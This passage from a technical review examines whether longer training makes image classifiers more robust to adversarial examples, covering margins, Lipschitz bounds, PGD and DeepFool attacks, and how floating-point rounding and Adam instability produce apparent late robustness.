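| StableMax, 32-bit | 97.3% (3,200) | 95.6% (5,661) | 97.3% (6,313) |

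The margins with the corrected formula closely match the predictions, while those with the standard formula stay near or below each format's threshold. The differences in accuracy are less certain, because accuracy with the standard formula in 32-bit precision varied by four to five percentage points between runs. For the two larger values of ε, the standard formula in 64-bit precision did as well as the corrected one in 32-bit precision. Either method avoids the rounding error in those cases, but the corrected formula doesn't need 64-bit arithmetic.

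Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting the average gradient removed the spikes here too, but test accuracy fell below 50% for the two smaller values of ε. Once rounding has removed the correct logit's gradient, subtracting the average restores only 1/31 of it, since there are 31 classes.

Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, and the margins rose past log(1/ε).

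## Does longer training make image classifiers harder to fool?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is robust on an input if no change up to a given size makes its prediction wrong. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack, a program that searches for changes that cause errors, on a set of test images. The share of images that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy.

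For a linear classifier without an intercept, the normalised margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, so widening it makes the classifier more robust on the training set. In the earlier example with training points (1, 0) and (0, 2), this distance grows from 0.791 at t = 10 to 0.857 at t = 1,000, so a change of length 0.8 can flip the prediction for a training point at the earlier time but not at the later one. *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression* (Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) found a late improvement on test points near the margin but not on ordinary test data. Robust accuracy could therefore rise long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off.

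### From margin to distance

In a deep network, the link between margin and distance depends on a Lipschitz constant, a number β such that changing the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most βr. If an image has a margin of m, every change shorter than m/β leaves the prediction correct. Scaling up the last layer multiplies m and β by the same factor, so larger outputs alone don't improve the guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same fact to detect attacks. A small change to an image can't take it far past the boundary, so an unusually small margin is a warning sign.

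But m/β is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. β must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, and the slope near a particular image may be much gentler. Training can also change both β and the margin.

A network with a larger normalised margin can even have a decision boundary closer to the training images. Suppose there are 1,000 training images, 500 in each of two classes. Each image is a vector of length 55 in 3,000 dimensions, at right angles to all the others. Two two-layer ReLU networks can classify them all with a raw margin of 1. One has a single neuron per class, which responds equally to every image in the class. The other has a neuron for each image, with a bias that keeps it inactive on the other 999.

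| Network | Squared norm of weights | Normalised margin | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class | 1.6 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| One neuron per image | 2,001 | 0.0005 | at least 27 |

Sharing neurons keeps the weights small but lets many tiny changes to an image add up. An attacker can move any image to the first network's decision boundary by subtracting a thousandth of every image in its own class and adding a thousandth of every image in the other class.

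*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient flow leads to this kind of weakness in two-layer ReLU networks of any width. If the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other and few enough compared with the number of dimensions, every network that is a KKT point of the max-margin problem is easy to fool, although robust networks exist. A single small change, added for one class and subtracted for the other, flips the prediction on every training example. In the paper's experiments, the same change also fooled networks on almost all examples in much larger datasets, which the theorem does not cover. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for clustered data, where gradient flow finds networks that predict well on new examples but are not robust.

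Even when training leads to the most robust solution, getting there can take extremely long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. From almost every starting point with a low enough loss, gradient descent approaches this boundary, but after t steps the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/log t. When the biases start at zero, the boundary begins at 0, moves away early in training and then slowly returns. In about a tenth of their successful runs, getting within 0.01 of the best distance would take more than 10^40 steps.

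### Two studies that found gains

Lyu and Li measured the robustness of the MNIST network whose normalised margin grew 21-fold between epochs 38 and 10,000. They took copies of the network saved at five points in training and ran a standard attack on each, searching for the smallest change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, that makes the network misclassify it.

On the training images, robust accuracy against changes shorter than about 0.3 rose from each saved network to the next. (Pixel values ran from 0 to 1.) On the test images, the five networks had almost the same robust accuracy against changes shorter than about 0.2. Against longer changes, robust accuracy rose through the first four networks, up to epoch 935. The final network was clearly more robust than the first, but not always more robust than those in between, although its margin was 2.6 times that of the fourth. Lyu and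 Li suggest that the local Lipschitz constant changed during training. The guarantee is also loose, because even with β = 1, a normalised margin of 0.0012 would only guarantee robustness to changes shorter than 0.0012.

Papyan and colleagues tested the 21 networks they had selected from their 480 runs. They used the DeepFool attack, which approximates the network by a linear classifier near the image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the prediction changes. They divided the length of the total change by the length of the image and averaged this ratio over 100 test images per network. From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, the ratio rose by 0.2452 on average, but the median rise was only 0.0252.

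The typical gain was about a tenth of the published mean. At least 11 of the 21 networks gained no more than 0.0252, so the other ten must account for about 95% of the total gain. Those ten gained 0.49 on average, or about half the length of the image. Changes that large are not slight, and DeepFool may have missed shorter ones that would also have worked.

Papyan and colleagues link the gain to neural collapse, but later evidence for this link is mixed. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) compares two methods of training networks to resist attacks. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, led to strong collapse, but a method called TRADES led to none, so a network can be robust without collapsing.

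*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to suspect that longer training makes networks less robust. It derives an upper bound on a network's vulnerability that grows with the number of epochs and the size of the initial weights, though a rising upper bound does not show that the vulnerability itself rises.

### Robustness that appears late

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported a much larger effect, called delayed robustness. The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Adam and attacked it throughout training. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy by 200,000. They saw similar late rises in fully connected networks on MNIST, in other convolutional networks, and in a small language model.

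Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance, called the radius, of its original value. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.06 allows each pixel to change by about 15 of the 255 brightness levels.

A ReLU network divides its input space into many small regions and is linear within each one. The boundaries between regions are where neurons switch on or off. Humayun and colleagues counted how many neurons switched near each image. The count typically fell early in training, rose, then fell again, and accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise around the second fall. By then, many region boundaries had moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. They concluded that this rearrangement made the networks robust.

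The effect appeared earlier when the networks had more neurons or more correctly labelled training images. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and is standard in ResNets, prevented the effect or greatly delayed it.

### An attack with no gradient to follow

van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the late rise in December 2026 but found that most of it came from failures of the attack. PGD needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel. If the computer rounds that gradient to zero, PGD cannot improve on its starting point, however close the boundary is.

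A classifier for one-pixel images shows how this happens. Let its score for the positive class be c(x − 0.5), where x is the pixel's value, and let a positive image have x = 0.51. A change of just over 0.01 fools the classifier, whatever c is. At c = 100, the margin is 1 and the size of the cross-entropy loss's gradient is about 27. At c = 20,000, the margin is 200 and the gradient is about 10^(−83), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The classifier now appears perfectly robust to PGD, although the boundary hasn't moved. At less extreme margins, softmax collapse removes only the correct class's part of the gradient, so PGD may step in a poor direction.

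Van den Beemt and colleagues therefore shrank the logits before calculating the attack's gradient, so that no two differed by more than 20. This doesn't change any predictions, but it gives PGD a usable gradient again. They also used AutoAttack+, a collection of several attacks. The table shows their results for cross-entropy after a million training steps, with a radius of 0.06.

| Network and precision | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy with shrunken logits |
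|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, 32-bit | Rises late | Much lower, but not zero |
| Fully connected, MNIST, 64-bit | No late rise | No late rise |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 32-bit | Rises suddenly | Practically zero |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 64-bit | Rises later | Practically zero |

In the ResNet, the apparent robustness was almost entirely an artefact of limited numerical precision. Using 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the problem, because the network's skip connections let the logits grow so fast that they soon exceeded its limits too.

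The MNIST network also showed late robustness when trained with squared loss, which has no softmax to collapse. The cause here was Adam, whose steps became too large after the gradients had been tiny for a long time. The loss became unstable, many neurons stopped responding to any training image, and ordinary accuracy fell. Raising Adam's stability constant from 10^(−8) to 10^(−4) prevented these problems and the late rise in robust accuracy under PGD. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that limits how much its steps can grow, had the same effect. It also stopped the late fall in the number of neurons switching near the training images, so the rearrangement that Humayun and colleagues described may itself be a result of unstable training.

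On MNIST, networks whose loss had been unstable kept some robustness under the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even these attacks may miss some image changes that would fool the networks, or that losing neurons leaves a simpler network that really is harder to fool.

These results overturn the claim that the ResNet becomes robust at a radius of 0.06, but they don't test the findings of the two earlier studies. Lyu and Li did not use Adam, and they calculated the training loss in a way that kept it from rounding to zero. Their attack also compares logits directly, so softmax collapse cannot remove its gradient. Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and their attack, DeepFool, also works from the logits. Their CIFAR-10 runs lasted about 137,000 steps, far fewer than the million in the 2026 experiments. Lyu and Li's full run was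 longer, at about six million steps, but most of the gain in robustness came within the first 560,000. The gains in both studies could still be partly artefacts, because neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

### Smaller changes

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) found that robust accuracy still rose late in training under a stronger attack, though only against smaller changes. Under AutoAttack, which includes one method that needs no gradients, the rise appeared at a radius of 0.03 for a fully connected network on MNIST and 0.0025 for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level. The ResNet could have become slightly more robust at that scale and still have had no protection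 at a radius of 0.06, 24 times as large.

Fahradyan and colleagues also saw a late rise in two Vision Transformers with skip connections and layer normalisation. Van den Beemt and colleagues argue that networks with both skip connections and normalisation should show no such effect under strong attacks, but they did not test any such networks. The two studies also used different radii here. Fahradyan and colleagues limited most of AutoAttack's searches to 10 steps, which makes the attack weaker than usual.

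Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the robustness to massive activations, a handful of values inside the network that grow far larger than the rest. These can keep neurons from switching on or off when the input changes slightly. To test this, they set the four largest activations in one of the transformers to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 40% to 22%, but only to 39% when they zeroed four random activations instead. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 72% to 59%, so zeroing the largest activations damaged the network more generally. A network also isn't necessarily robust just because its neurons don't switch, since one that is perfectly linear around an image can still have a decision boundary close by. They trained all their networks with Adam and did not compare optimisers or levels of precision, so unstable training may have contributed to the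 robustness they measured.
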